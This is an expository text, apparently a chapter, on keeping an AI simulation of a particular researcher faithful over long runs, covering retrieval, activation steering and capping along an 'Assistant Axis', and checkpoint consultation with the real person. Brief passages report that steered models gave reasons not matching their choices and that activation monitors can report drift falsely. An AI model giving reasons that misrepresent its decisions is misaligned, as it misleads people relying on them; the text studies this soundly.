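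### Raising fidelity above its starting level

Retrieval can raise fidelity above its starting level in two ways. One is by giving the model text that was not in the packet. The packet can quote perhaps ten of the 3,000 passages, and the others may contain the researcher's opinion on a question nobody anticipated when choosing those ten. Retrieval should help most when the corpus covers the subject under discussion, since the papers that helped the models Gu and colleagues tested were those on the same topic.

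The other way is to select the relevant part of what the model already has. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tested this by predicting whether 30 people from the Twin-2K-500 survey would buy 20 products. With a person's full survey record in the context, the model was right 57.3 per cent of the time. With only the answers to seven relevant questions, on spending habits and taste in brands, and a learned rule for applying them, it was right 62.3 per cent of the time. When the predictions were compared with the same people's answers in a second round, the figures were 55.8 and 62.6 per cent. The people gave the same answer in both rounds 85 per cent of the time.

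This effect of presentation is larger than the one Toubia and colleagues found when they varied the prompt format, though some of it may come from the rule rather than the selection. Zhang and colleagues also found that selection matters more as the record grows. On a test of simulated users with histories of about 128,000 tokens, a model scored 32.3 per cent when given the whole history, barely above the 31.2 per cent it scored with none, and 52.6 per cent when given retrieved passages. With histories of 32,000 tokens, it did slightly better with the whole history (61.3 per cent) than with a single search (59.1 per cent).

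An average can hide the harm that retrieval does when the corpus lacks an answer. Suppose the simulated researcher, with only its packet, matches the original on 124 of 200 held-out questions at step 0. The corpus has relevant passages for 120 of them, and retrieval raises the matches on these from 74 to 90. On the other 80, the nearest passage is misleading, and matches fall from 50 to 44. The total rises to 134, so A(0) goes from 0.62 to 0.67, but the simulation gets worse on the questions where the original's judgment would be most useful. Builders should report the two groups separately. With the same share of switched answers as in the earlier example, detecting a rise of 0.05 takes about 680 questions.

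Held-out tests understate one benefit of retrieval because they measure only how much related passages help. In real use, the simulation will sometimes get a question that the person has already answered in their writings, and retrieval can find that answer.

As with re-insertion, the comparison needs a placebo, here passages on the same subject by another researcher. If those raise the score just as much, the improvement comes from knowledge of the subject and not from anything specific to the person.

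## Steering the model's activations toward the person

Re-insertion and retrieval change the text the model reads, while steering changes its activations. A steering vector takes up no room in the context window, and builders can apply it at every token, so it doesn't get further away as the run gets longer. It can serve as an anchor only if something in the activations corresponds to one person's judgment.

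### Making and adding a vector

The usual recipe compares two sets of answers. To make a vector for scepticism, builders tell the model to be sceptical in some prompts and credulous in others. They ask the same questions under both instructions and record the activations at one layer while the model answers. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the vector as

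v = (1/|D<sup>+</sup>|) Σ<sub>x in D⁺</sub> h(x) − (1/|D<sup>−</sup>|) Σ<sub>x in D⁻</sub> h(x)

Here D<sup>+</sup> is the set of answers that show the trait, D<sup>−</sup> is the set of answers that do not, and h(x) is the average activation over the tokens of answer x. Researchers call such vectors "persona vectors" when they represent character traits.

Sun and Zhang (2026), *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector representing altruism from a model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, each posed under five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions. A judge model rated the altruism of every answer from 0 to 100. Because models sometimes ignore their instructions, they kept only the pairs in which the answer given under the altruistic instruction scored at least 50 and the other scored less than 50.

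The subtraction should cancel whatever the two sets share, such as topic and language, but anything that differs along with the trait stays in the vector. If the sceptical answers are also longer, the vector will partly represent length.

During the run, the program adds the vector to the activation at the chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the sceptical answers average (2, 5) and the credulous ones (1, 2), then v is (1, 3). With α = 0.5, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (0.5, 5.5), and the later layers work from the changed numbers. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

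### Finding a layer and a strength

Builders find the best layer and strength by trial. Zeng and colleagues tried five layers and six strengths for each trait, which took about ten hours on one graphics processor for the model Qwen3-8B and nearly thirteen on a different processor for gpt-oss-20b. The best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for steering settings in two stages. They first chose the layer at which steering changed a questionnaire score most, then tested strengths at that layer in finer steps. They discarded any setting at which the model completed fewer than 80 per cent of its tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B the best layer ranged from 5 to 18 depending on the trait. They measured strength as a fraction of the activation's length, and used fractions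 up to a half in Llama but only up to a twentieth in Gemma-3-4B. Settings found for one model are therefore of little use for another.

Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*). As they increased the steering strength, the trait became more visible and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A larger distance between the positive and negative activations did not predict better steering (correlation −0.045). In the one persona they report in detail, a vegan advocate, vectors made from more examples still worked at higher strengths. For a simulated researcher, this is a reason to make the vector from all the available referee reports rather than a few especially characteristic ones.

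### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to control persona drift through activations. They set out to map the characters a model can play, and listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They did this with three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model scored how fully each answer took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the successful answers to get that role's vector.

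Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which the role vectors varied most, and found that between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. The strongest direction was nearly the same in all three models. It had bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default assistant close to the second end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activation minus the average of all the fully played roles.

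Steering models' activations away from the assistant made them take on roles more completely. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it, but with moderate steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made models mystical and theatrical. A simulated researcher steered this way might stop calling itself an AI but start inventing a biography that contradicts the real researcher's.

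To keep models from drifting away from the assistant, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation lies along it, and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 5. If the activation lies at 3, min(−2, 0) = −2, so capping adds 2v and moves it to 5. If it lies at 6, min(1, 0) = 0, so it doesn't change. Unlike ordinary steering, which pushes at every token, capping acts only when the activation falls below τ.

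This suits the way these models drift. Their replies follow the latest message so closely that any message can push them away from the assistant, and the next message could undo a one-time correction.

Lu and colleagues chose τ from the positions of 912,000 answers, some by the assistant and some in other roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability among four candidates. They report that the assistant's average answer also lies roughly there. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half.

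The test used 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a harmful request. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of them. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same scores, so the benefit on new prompts could be somewhat smaller. When they replayed several long conversations with capping on, the models stopped encouraging one user's delusions and treated another's suicidal thoughts as signs of distress.

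### Holding a different region

The same cap would work against a simulated person, because it keeps the model in the assistant character that the simulation is supposed to leave. In one of the replayed conversations, a user had told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. The capped model still accepted the role, but it steered the user's requests towards ethical alternatives or refused them. That is the right outcome for a criminal role, but a capped simulation of a researcher might also keep the researcher's name and turns of phrase while giving the assistant's advice.

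Builders would have to hold the model in a different region. They could adapt the method to do this, though the adaptation is untested. They would ask a few hundred questions of a fresh simulation that has just read the core packet, record its activations, and do the same with a comparison character. Subtracting the character's average activations from the simulation's gives a vector p. The formula above sets a floor, and replacing min with max turns it into a ceiling, as Lu and colleagues note. If the middle half of the fresh simulation's answers lie between 4 and 9 along p, builders can set the floor at 4 and the ceiling at 9. The ceiling guards against caricature, which a floor alone would permit.

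The comparison character determines what p contains. If it is the default assistant, p will probably mostly represent being a person and a researcher, so holding it would keep the simulation a researcher but not necessarily this one. If it is the same model simulating other researchers in the field, p represents how this person differs from them. That difference is smaller and takes more examples to measure.

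Like re-insertion, even a good band along a persona direction could correct only drift, and it might miss much of that. Lu and colleagues found that the directions from their role analysis accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations across replies to ordinary chat messages. They think the rest probably concerns content and syntax. Whether a plan needs testing on three sizes of model is a matter of content, so the simulation's answer might change even if its activations stay within the band.

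### Whether one person has a direction

Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours included impersonations of public figures, among them Alan Turing, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking. They made a vector for each behaviour from 200 examples, added it at layer 15, and compared the results with simply telling the same model whom to be. A judge model scored how well the answers showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100:

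| Behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but cannot give it knowledge. For example, adding a Marie Curie vector does not make the model recall that she discovered radium. Averaged across all behaviours, steered answers were also less relevant to the question than prompted ones (44.0 compared with about 80) and less coherent (49.3 compared with about 88).

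The study used one small model and one layer, and the judge may have favoured exaggerated impressions. Still, the same set-up worked well for personality traits, so poor technique is unlikely to explain the 38-point gap. The vector also had to supply the whole identity, whereas a simulated researcher would have the core packet in context. The result is good evidence against replacing the packet with a vector, but little evidence about whether adding a vector to the packet would help.

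Some methods draw on real people's writing. *SteerX* (2025) derives a direction from a user's past queries and the user's own replies. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) makes one vector for a person's general writing habits and others for particular contexts, then retrieves the ones that fit the request. *FleetPilot* (2026) computes a new direction for each query and also keeps retrieved passages in the prompt. The paper cautions that a contrast between two sets of activations may not isolate the user's preferences.

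If the person is a researcher, builders could compare their referee reports with the default assistant's reports on the same papers, so the topics match. Rewriting both sets in neutral prose would remove much of the style, leaving mostly the verdicts and the reasons for them. But averaging over many reports keeps only what the verdicts have in common, which may just be that the person is harsher than the assistant.

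An invented example shows how little this could help. The original would reject 60 of 100 research plans. The simulation rejects 20, including 18 that the original would reject, so they agree on 18 rejections and 38 acceptances, or 56 plans. Adding a harshness vector makes the simulation reject 40 of the 80 plans it had accepted. The original would reject 42 of those 80, so if the new rejections fall at random, about 21 are right and 19 are wrong. The simulation now rejects as many plans as the original, but their agreement has risen only from 56 plans to about 58.

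The controls for steering are another researcher's vector and a random vector of the same length. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks controls such as random vectors.

### Building a person from traits

If a model has no usable direction for a particular person, builders might combine directions for that person's traits. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made vectors for both ends of the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Most traits responded strongly to steering. At a strength of 2, ratings of outgoing behaviour rose from 45 to 98 out of 100, and ratings of nervousness from 13 to 97. Dependability stayed at about 93 because the model was already dependable, and self-interest rose only from 8 to 21.

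The vectors could also be combined. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector lowered agreeableness while extraversion stayed high. On one benchmark, the method scored 9.60 and fine-tuning scored 9.61.

Feng and colleagues then let the steering strengths vary during a conversation. Before each reply, the model read the persona's description and the situation and predicted an adjustment from −2 to +2 for each trait. The system ignored adjustments of 0.5 or less in either direction and added the rest to the strengths. In a test of 800 scenarios across 100 dialogues, this method won up to 91 per cent of comparisons. Its weakness for preventing drift is that the model that drifts also sets the adjustments. If a simulated researcher has become too agreeable, the model may not lower its agreeableness.

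Traits also interact. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering changed Big Five scores almost in proportion to its strength, but the traits did not move independently. For example, agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in ten models. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, using the highest strength for both vectors. Both traits survived in 64 pairs, and one suppressed the other in 67. In the remaining 40, both scored much lower than when steered alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default. Gentler settings might combine better. But the traits that set an unusual researcher apart are likely to be ones the model lacks by default, as in those 40 pairs.

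Zai and colleagues made vectors directly from characters who scored high on two traits at once, then tried to reconstruct each joint vector from the separate vectors for its two traits. Those two vectors reconstructed it better than unrelated pairs did, but left a substantial part of it unexplained. Adding separate vectors for "sceptical" and "generous to students" may therefore miss how one person combines the two traits.

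Personality traits don't identify a particular person. Five traits at five levels each give 3,125 possible profiles, so many people share the same one, and two researchers with the same profile can disagree about every open question in their field.

### Ratings and choices

Sun and Zhang tested whether steering changes a model's decisions as well as how it talks. They steered Qwen2.5-7B in economic games and recorded both its decisions and a judge model's rating of its answers. In the Dictator Game, the player receives $100 and decides how much to give away. The unsteered model gave $15 on average, and steering towards altruism raised this to as much as $55.

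The judge's ratings did not always match the model's choices. In a game about making amends for a past loss, raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the amount offered by only half. Steering with a forgiveness vector raised the forgiveness rating in every game but made the model's choices less forgiving in several of them. In the trust games, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious sum of about $30, which the judge rated as forgiving. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the other player and see what it might gain by investing.

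A simulated researcher steered towards scepticism could fail in the same way, expressing more doubt but still approving the same plans. Builders who choose the steering strength by how sceptical the text sounds would miss this, so they should extract the simulation's verdicts and compare them with the real researcher's.

Steering the model's own trait also did not fully carry over to its beliefs about others. Sun and Zhang had to make a separate vector to change how generous the model expected another player to be, and it worked better than the vector for the model's own altruism. Being a careful experimenter and expecting other laboratories to be careful may likewise need to be steered separately.

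The study covers one model with 7 billion parameters and mostly single decisions between strangers, so the size of these gaps could differ elsewhere.

### Reading activations instead of changing them

Some directions in a model's activations are more useful for detecting a trait than for producing it. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. For each Big Five trait, they fitted a direction that predicted a character's score from the model's activations. The directions also cleanly separated adjectives associated with each trait from their opposites, although the fitting did not use these adjectives.

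Steering along the same directions was much less reliable. When the model had to pick the five of ten statements that best described it, one kind of vector moved its choices from introverted to extraverted as intended. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. Steering also hardly changed the model's answers in free writing.

This result is discouraging for builders who plan to keep a core packet in the context, but the test had two peculiarities. Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas most other studies apply it throughout the reply. Steering towards extraversion also could add little to a character already described as an extravert. Feng and colleagues did improve replies with a persona description present, by steering in directions compatible with it. Steering may work better when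 it supports the packet than when it contradicts it, though neither study compared the two cases.

Reading a direction may be more practical than steering with it. The model already computes its activations, so measuring how far each reply lies along p takes almost no extra computation, unlike a test with forked copies. Lu and colleagues suggest using positions on the Assistant Axis to monitor models in use. For a simulated person, this reading would measure only surface consistency, meaning how closely the run resembles its own start. Before relying on it, builders would have to check in several runs that A(t) falls when the reading does.

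There is a further difficulty, which is mathematical. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that the effect of steering does not single out one vector. For a small push, the model's output changes by approximately

Δo ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Usually there are directions v<sub>0</sub> for which Jv<sub>0</sub> = 0, meaning that the output ignores them. Then J(v + v<sub>0</sub>) = Jv, so v and v + v<sub>0</sub> steer the model identically.

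Two vectors can steer a model equally well but give different measurements of whether it has moved. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the output is their sum. Adding either (2, 0) or (1, 1) to the activation raises the output by 2. The activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both produce an output of 4, but their dot products with (2, 0) are 6 and 2, while their dot products with (1, 1) are both 4. A monitor based on (2, 0) would therefore report drift that has no effect on the output, and a cap based on (2, 0) would change the output by correcting that drift.

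Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested this in two small models with five traits. Adding random perpendicular directions to a vector barely changed the results. In one case, two methods produced vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but affected sentiment about equally. Two vectors would also seem equivalent if neither had much effect, so the proof is stronger evidence than these tests, though it holds only while the push is small. Builders who use capping or monitoring can reduce the risk by computing p in two or three ways and checking that the readings agree.

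### Steering over many turns

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) followed steering through 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. The targets were five concepts, and each turn after the first referred back to the earlier ones. The score is the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept:

| Method | First reply (%) | Last reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from a difference of averages | 36 | 10 |
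| Linear-AcT, another steering method | 52 | 37 |
| System prompt | 91 | 71 |
| The paper's own steering method | 93 | 80 |

Replies steered with the standard vector were poor at the start and then fell into repetitive loops. Each steered reply and its stored activations stay in the context, so the next reply builds on text that steering has already distorted. Replies guided by the system prompt drifted, as in the studies of prompting, but remained far better than those steered with the standard vector. Only the new method ended up better than the prompt, and the researchers who designed it also ran the test.

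*DIAL* (2026) trained a form of steering that acts at every token, but it still weakened in ten-turn conversations, scoring on average 0.65 points lower in turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked separately. Training on examples preceded by one to four unrelated turns largely solved the problem. The score then stayed between 1.33 and 1.49, compared with 0.75 for the original version at turn 10. It would therefore make sense to record the activations for p from copies forked deep in long runs, with the core packet freshly inserted, as well as from short conversations.

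Repetition is worth measuring directly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures the share of sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn, and the share of four-word sequences that have already appeared. Both rise as a conversation gets longer, even without steering, so a steered run has to be compared with an unsteered run of the same length.

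Twenty turns is far fewer than the 100 steps in the running example, and these studies steered models towards concepts, honesty or compassion, not towards a particular person.

### What a builder has to give up

Like split-softmax, steering requires changing the model's internal calculations, so builders generally have to run an open-weight model themselves. If a closed model is better at research, they give up that advantage for an uncertain gain in fidelity. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning. A simulated researcher would probably rely on such reasoning, and capping may behave differently when the model writes several pages of it before each answer.

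Output quality also falls as steering strength rises. Frising and Balcells's model produced gibberish at strengths above 0.4. At the extremes, Sun and Zhang's model became grandiose, varied its answers less and occasionally switched between English and Chinese. It also sometimes gave reasons that did not match its final choice. This mismatch is more dangerous than gibberish, which is easy to catch, because the person being simulated may read only the choice and assume that the reasons support it.

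## Consulting the living person at checkpoints

Re-insertion, retrieval and steering all use material the person has already produced. Consulting the person at checkpoints adds judgments they make during the run, on problems that had not come up when the builders collected the corpus.

The simulated researcher in the earlier example approved a plan to pay people to label 50,000 model answers as honest or deceptive. Suppose the real researcher reads the same plan and rejects it, because they would first have people label 200 answers to see whether anyone can recognise deception at all. The packet, the search and the steering vector could not have supplied that judgment, because the researcher had not formed it until someone asked.

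### One consultation, step by step

Builders save the state of the run every few steps. At a checkpoint, they pause it and choose questions for the living person. Eight questions at five minutes each take 40 minutes of the person's time. Four could be about decisions that much of the later work depends on, two could come from the simulation's list of questions the corpus doesn't settle, and two could be about decisions picked at random from the rest. The random ones matter because a drifted simulation may be confident about the things it has got wrong.

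The living person should judge the source material, not the simulation's account of it. If the simulation has misread a paper and the person sees only its summary, they will probably agree with the misreading. Someone who hasn't seen the simulation's verdict should write the question the person answers.

The builders record the simulation's verdict first, either from its work or by asking a forked copy. The living person then answers without seeing that verdict, and states how confident they are, their main reason, and what would change their mind. The builders compare the two verdicts only after the person has answered.

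| Comparison | What the builders do |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, same reason | Continue the run |
| Same verdict, different reason | Give the simulation the original's reason, since the agreement may be luck |
| Different verdicts, and the simulation had read something the original had not | Show the original that material, ask again and keep both answers |
| Different verdicts on the same material | Correct the run, or go back |

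If no later work depends on the mistake, the builders can insert the living person's answer just before the next step. If later work does depend on it, they should return to the last state before the mistake, add the answer there and run the later steps again. Leaving the faulty work in place takes less computation, but the context would still contain pages of argument for the wrong conclusion.

The builders can find the last good state without taking any of the original's time. Suppose the simulation agreed with the original at step 40 and disagreed at step 80, and the builders saved the run every five steps. They fork the state from step 60 and ask it the disputed question. If it answers correctly, they try step 70, and if not, step 50. Testing three saved states is enough to find the five-step stretch where the answer changed, provided that the simulation kept answering wrongly after the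 change. Several copies should answer each time.

The builders then add the living person's answer to the corpus, with its question and date. They can no longer use that question to test the simulation, so they need a separate set of held-out questions.

### Why mistakes multiply during a run

The theory behind consultation comes from imitation learning, the study of how programs can learn to copy an expert's decisions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner trained only on situations the expert encountered. If the learner errs in a share ε of them, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to copy and makes more mistakes.

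If a simulation has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake at each step, and a mistake wastes that step and every later one, a run of 100 steps wastes 4.9 steps on average and a run of 200 wastes 18.8, nearly four times as many. If each mistake wasted only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, has the learner act while the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches. It adds those answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. The extra loss is then about uTε, where T is the run's length, ε is the error on situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. This loss grows only in proportion to the run's length. In tests on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

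Like the first learner's training data, a corpus records judgments only about situations the original got into. By step 60, the simulation may be weighing a plan that exists only because of its own choice at step 20. Builders should ask the original about that plan, not about a similar one from the original's past.

### Asking when the models disagree

DAgger needs the expert to say what they would do in every situation the learner reaches, which no busy researcher could do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks the person only when it is unsure. It keeps many candidate models of the person and gives more weight to those that predicted the person's past choices well. At each step, it assigns each possible action the lowest probability given by any of the most heavily weighted models. These probabilities usually add up to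 less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

For example, suppose there are two leading candidates. One predicts a 70 per cent chance that the original will approve a plan, a 20 per cent chance of asking for changes and a 10 per cent chance of rejecting it. The other predicts 50, 40 and 10. The lower figures for each response are 50, 20 and 10, which add up to 80, so the imitator asks the original the remaining 20 per cent of the time. If the candidates agreed completely, it would never ask.

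Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's questions to the person become rarer over time. They also bound how likely the imitator is to cause an event that would have been very unlikely with the person in charge. Their result doesn't require the situation to restart after a failure, so it suits a research project that happens only once.

In an example of the method, an imitator stands in for an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client ever quit. It asked at 1.5 per cent of all steps, but at about 4 per cent of those that involved a real decision, because no client needs a restaurant at most steps. This result is far better than the theory guarantees, since the proven limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities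 of asking exceeds 10<sup>44</sup> for these settings.

Builders have no such list of candidates for a real person, but they could consult the person whenever several runs of the simulation disagree. The main weakness of this method is that runs can agree and still be wrong, which is another reason to include random questions.

### When asking adds nothing

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the idea that a learner needs to ask at all. They study a learner that copies recorded runs using the logarithmic loss, the training objective that language models use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

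8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from. The length of the run does not appear, although R grows with it if every step earns its own reward.

The learner and the expert follow the same path until the learner first departs from what the expert would do, so the chance that it ever departs is the same whether measured along the expert's path or the learner's. If training makes that chance small for whole runs, the learner seldom reaches unfamiliar situations. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of asking the expert during the run can improve on this in general, even when mistakes are easy to repair.

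In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with the run's length. It did increase in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complicated expert.

They also describe cases where asking helps a great deal, though they call some of their examples contrived. In one, a learner can immediately find out which of two possible experts it is copying by entering a situation the expert would never enter and asking there. Builders can similarly ask the original about an invented plan. If the corpus leaves it unclear whether the original objects to small models or only to testing a single size, they can ask about a plan that tests three small sizes.

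In some problems, a learner gains far more from an expert who says how bad each option would be than from one who only names the best. At a checkpoint, getting this information takes one extra question to the person: "How much would it matter if we did the other thing?"

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reply that the result of Foster and colleagues counts the expert's effort in whole runs. If each answer counts separately, asking can take less effort than copying. Roughly, asking is worthwhile when a question takes less than R/μ times the effort of one recorded decision, where μ is the most harm one mistake can do if the expert takes over. With R = 100 and μ = 5, a question could take up to about 20 times the effort and still be worthwhile. In four simulated robot-control tasks, their method often needed far fewer expert answers than copying did, though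 the advantage was smaller on the easier tasks.

### Which assumptions fail for a researcher

| Assumption | Who relies on it | For a simulated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| One of the candidate models matches the expert exactly | Cohen and colleagues, Foster and colleagues, Li and Zhang | Fails, as the starting gap suggests |
| The learner has records of complete runs | Foster and colleagues | Mostly fails, because papers show results and few of the steps |
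| The expert always answers the same way | Foster and colleagues for the bound above, Li and Zhang | Fails |
| Mistakes are cheap to repair | Ross and colleagues, Li and Zhang | Holds if builders can return to a saved state |
| The learner trains on each answer | Ross and colleagues, Li and Zhang | Usually fails, because answers only enter the context or corpus |

The first failure matters most for long runs. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove that when a learner can't match the expert exactly, its error relative to the best available model can grow in proportion to the sequence's length under any next-token training objective. Inconsistent experts are a smaller problem. Foster and colleagues bound the shortfall in that case, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four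 times as many records.

The argument that asking is unnecessary therefore doesn't apply to a simulated researcher. Neither do the guarantees for methods that involve asking, since they depend on assumptions from the same table. The theory supports asking about situations the run has reached and keeping mistakes easy to undo, but it doesn't predict how much a consultation will help.

### How often to ask

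A simple cost calculation shows how often to consult the person being simulated. Let h be the chance that a run that is still on course goes wrong at any given step, w the cost of a wasted step, and q the cost of a consultation. Suppose builders consult the person every k steps, and each consultation finds and corrects any error.

The run goes wrong in a given interval with a probability of about hk. When it does, the error happens halfway through the interval on average, so it wastes about k/2 steps. The expected waste is hk²/2 steps per interval. Adding the consultation and dividing by k gives the cost per step:

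q/k + hwk/2

The first term falls as k rises and the second term grows. Setting the derivative, −q/k² + hw/2, to zero gives the best interval:

k* = √(2q/(hw))

With h = 0.01, w = 1 and q = 8, k* is √1600, or 40 steps. A run of 100 steps would have consultations at steps 40 and 80 and a review of the finished work.

Consultations and waste then each add 0.2 per step, for a total of 0.4. With an interval of either 20 or 80 steps, the total would be 0.5, so an interval that is wrong by a factor of two raises it by only a quarter. Because the best interval depends on the square root of h, builders can misjudge h by a factor of four before the total rises that much.

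They can estimate h from their own consultations. If 3 out of 10 intervals of 40 steps contained an error, then (1 − h)<sup>40</sup> is about 0.7 and h is about 0.009. Until they have that record, a short interval is safer. The formula treats h as constant, but the simulated students drifted fastest at the start of the conversation, so it would be sensible to hold the first consultation well before step 40.

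The living person's convenience also matters. Cohen and colleagues describe work by other researchers who found it easier for an expert to answer several questions in a row than to be interrupted repeatedly over a long time. Those researchers' system kept asking until its estimated error fell well below the level that had prompted the first question. It asked more questions in total but interrupted less often.

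### When a consultation misses errors

Eight questions can't cover everything a simulation decided in 40 steps. Suppose that each consultation detects an existing error with probability d. An undetected error survives for another whole interval, and perhaps for several. On average it lasts k(1/d − 1/2) steps, which is k/2 when d = 1 and 3k/2 when d = 1/2. The best interval becomes

k* = √(q/(hw(1/d − 1/2)))

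With d = 1/2 this is 23 steps instead of 40.

The formula exaggerates the change because it assumes errors are rare, and counts new errors in a run that has already gone wrong. Tracking whether the run is on course at each step gives more accurate figures:

| | Detects every error | Detects half |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval, simple formula | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| Best interval, full calculation | 47 steps | 35 steps |
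| Cost per step at the best interval, full calculation | 0.38 | 0.58 |

If consultations miss half the errors, the total cost rises by about 50 per cent, and consulting more often recovers almost none of that. The cost per step is about 0.58 whether the interval is shortened or kept at 40 steps. Improving each consultation helps much more. If spending 12 instead of 8 on each one made it detect every error, the cost per step would fall to 0.45.

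Natural variation in the original's answers is one reason for missed errors. In the running example, the original repeats only 80 per cent of their answers, so even a simulation as reliable as the original would disagree with them on an average of 1.6 of 8 questions. If the builders treat a run as drifted when at least 4 of the 8 answers disagree, they would wrongly stop a good run about 6 per cent of the time. They would also catch only 64 per cent of simulations that agree with the original on half of all questions.

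The person's reasons and confidence levels help show how much a disagreement with the simulation matters. One disagreement in which the person is certain and gives a reason that applies to several later steps is better evidence of drift than three disagreements on close calls.

### People who approve what they see

Blinding guards against automation bias and choice blindness. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another option. In a typical experiment, a person picks one of two photographs, receives the other, and often explains why they preferred that one.

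People could be especially poor judges of their own simulation, because its answers use their vocabulary and favourite examples. A person asked "Is this what you would say?" may approve the conclusion because they recognise the style. No study seems to have tested this with a person and their own simulation.

The person being simulated sometimes has to see the simulation's work, for instance to judge whether a long argument holds up. The builders can first ask for the person's verdict on the problem, then show the argument and ask again. If the person moves toward the simulation's view, either the argument was good or the person deferred to it. To tell which, the builders can sometimes show an equally polished argument for the opposite conclusion. If the person moves toward that one too, they are deferring.

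The builders can test how well a review works by planting errors. With the original's agreement, they occasionally replace one of the simulation's verdicts with its opposite and see whether the original objects. If the original objects to 5 out of 10, the detection rate d is about 0.5. With only ten trials, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

### Views that change over months

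The person a simulation was built from keeps reading and thinking, so the corpus slowly goes out of date. Consultation is the only part of the system that would reveal a change of mind they haven't yet written about. When the person's answer contradicts the corpus, the builders should ask whether they have changed their view or only answered hastily.

Repeated consultation could also change the living person. Someone who spends months reading their own simulation's arguments may adopt some of them. Agreement would then rise without the simulation becoming any more faithful to the person the builders set out to simulate. To detect this, the builders can include questions on subjects the two have never discussed. If agreement rises only on subjects they have discussed, the person's views may have shifted toward the simulation's.

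### Whether simulated answers can replace some of the original's

Because the person being simulated has limited time, builders might hope to ask them fewer questions and let the simulation answer the rest. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues studied the same idea for surveys, asking how many human participants digital twins could replace without making the results less precise.

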